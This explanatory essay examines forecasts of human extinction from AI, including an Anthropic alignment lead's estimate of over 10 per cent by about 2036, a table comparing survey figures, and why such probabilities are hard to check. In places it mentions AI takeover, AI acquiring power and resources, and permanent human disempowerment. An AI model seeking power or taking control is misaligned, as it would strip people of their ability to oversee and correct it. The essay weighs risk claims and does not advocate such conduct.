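Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years working first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the companies' safety work was real but inadequate under the pressure of competition, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build advanced AI systems. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes his warning that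 AI would soon "acquire real power and resources".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues really believe AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

Hubinger's estimate is unusual because it specifies both an outcome and a deadline. It is also very high. AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the probability of extinction from AI by 2050 at 1.1 per cent, and Hubinger's estimate is at least nine times that for a period that ends 14 years earlier. If only a quarter of AI takeovers led to extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, a 10 per cent chance of extinction through takeover within ten years would require a 40 per cent chance of takeover in that time.

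The statement is good evidence that people with close knowledge of advanced AI sincerely fear it, but much weaker evidence for the number. Hubinger may know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, but he published no calculation, and as Stanciuc points out, this was a personal estimate. Geoffrey Hinton, who has himself given 10 to 20 per cent, told CNN that anyone offering such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

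Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. Lawmakers and investors began asking why companies were racing to build something their own staff considered so dangerous.

Some readers were unconvinced, including Benthall (2026), who noted in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that the warnings came as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. He also mocked the phrase in his title, which he took from the AI researcher Samuel Marks, by asking what could be as bad as extinction. Permanent disempowerment might be, but it is unclear from the phrase whether Marks meant that.

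Benthall's better objection concerns what counts as a risk from AI. If someone used AI to help cause a pandemic, the pathogen would cause the deaths, and better public health would protect people whether or not AI was involved. Forecasters have the same difficulty. Some on the 2026 panel thought AI was becoming so entangled with other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others treated war and disease as largely separate. Two forecasters who expect the same pandemic could therefore give different estimates for AI, because only one of them includes it.

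### Comparing the figures

Side by side, the main estimates differ in almost everything except that they concern AI:

| Whose estimate | What would count | Deadline | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 5% (median) |
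| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | 10% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Everyone dies | About 2036 | Over 10% |

Hubinger's estimate is far more pessimistic than the panel's, although the last two rows look alike. For the same outcome and deadline as Hubinger's, the panel's figure would be well below 10 per cent.

Nobody can check these estimates the way forecasters check a 10 per cent chance of rain, by counting how many of the days given that forecast were wet. Humanity's survival so far doesn't show that the risk of extinction has been low, because survivors would see a history without human extinction however great the danger had been. There is also no known case of another species building a superintelligence to use as a comparison.

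Human survival until 2036 would also provide little evidence about which estimates are right. A reader might think the probability of extinction over the decade is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. If humanity survives, that reader should still give the higher figure a 47 per cent chance of having been right, because both figures made survival likely.

Forecasts of disempowerment are even harder to check, because people don't agree on what it is. In February 2026, 59 people who work on existential risk gave a median probability of 25 per cent to extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One of them put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if people as they are today no longer existed. Those two could disagree in 2100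 about whether the forecast had come true.
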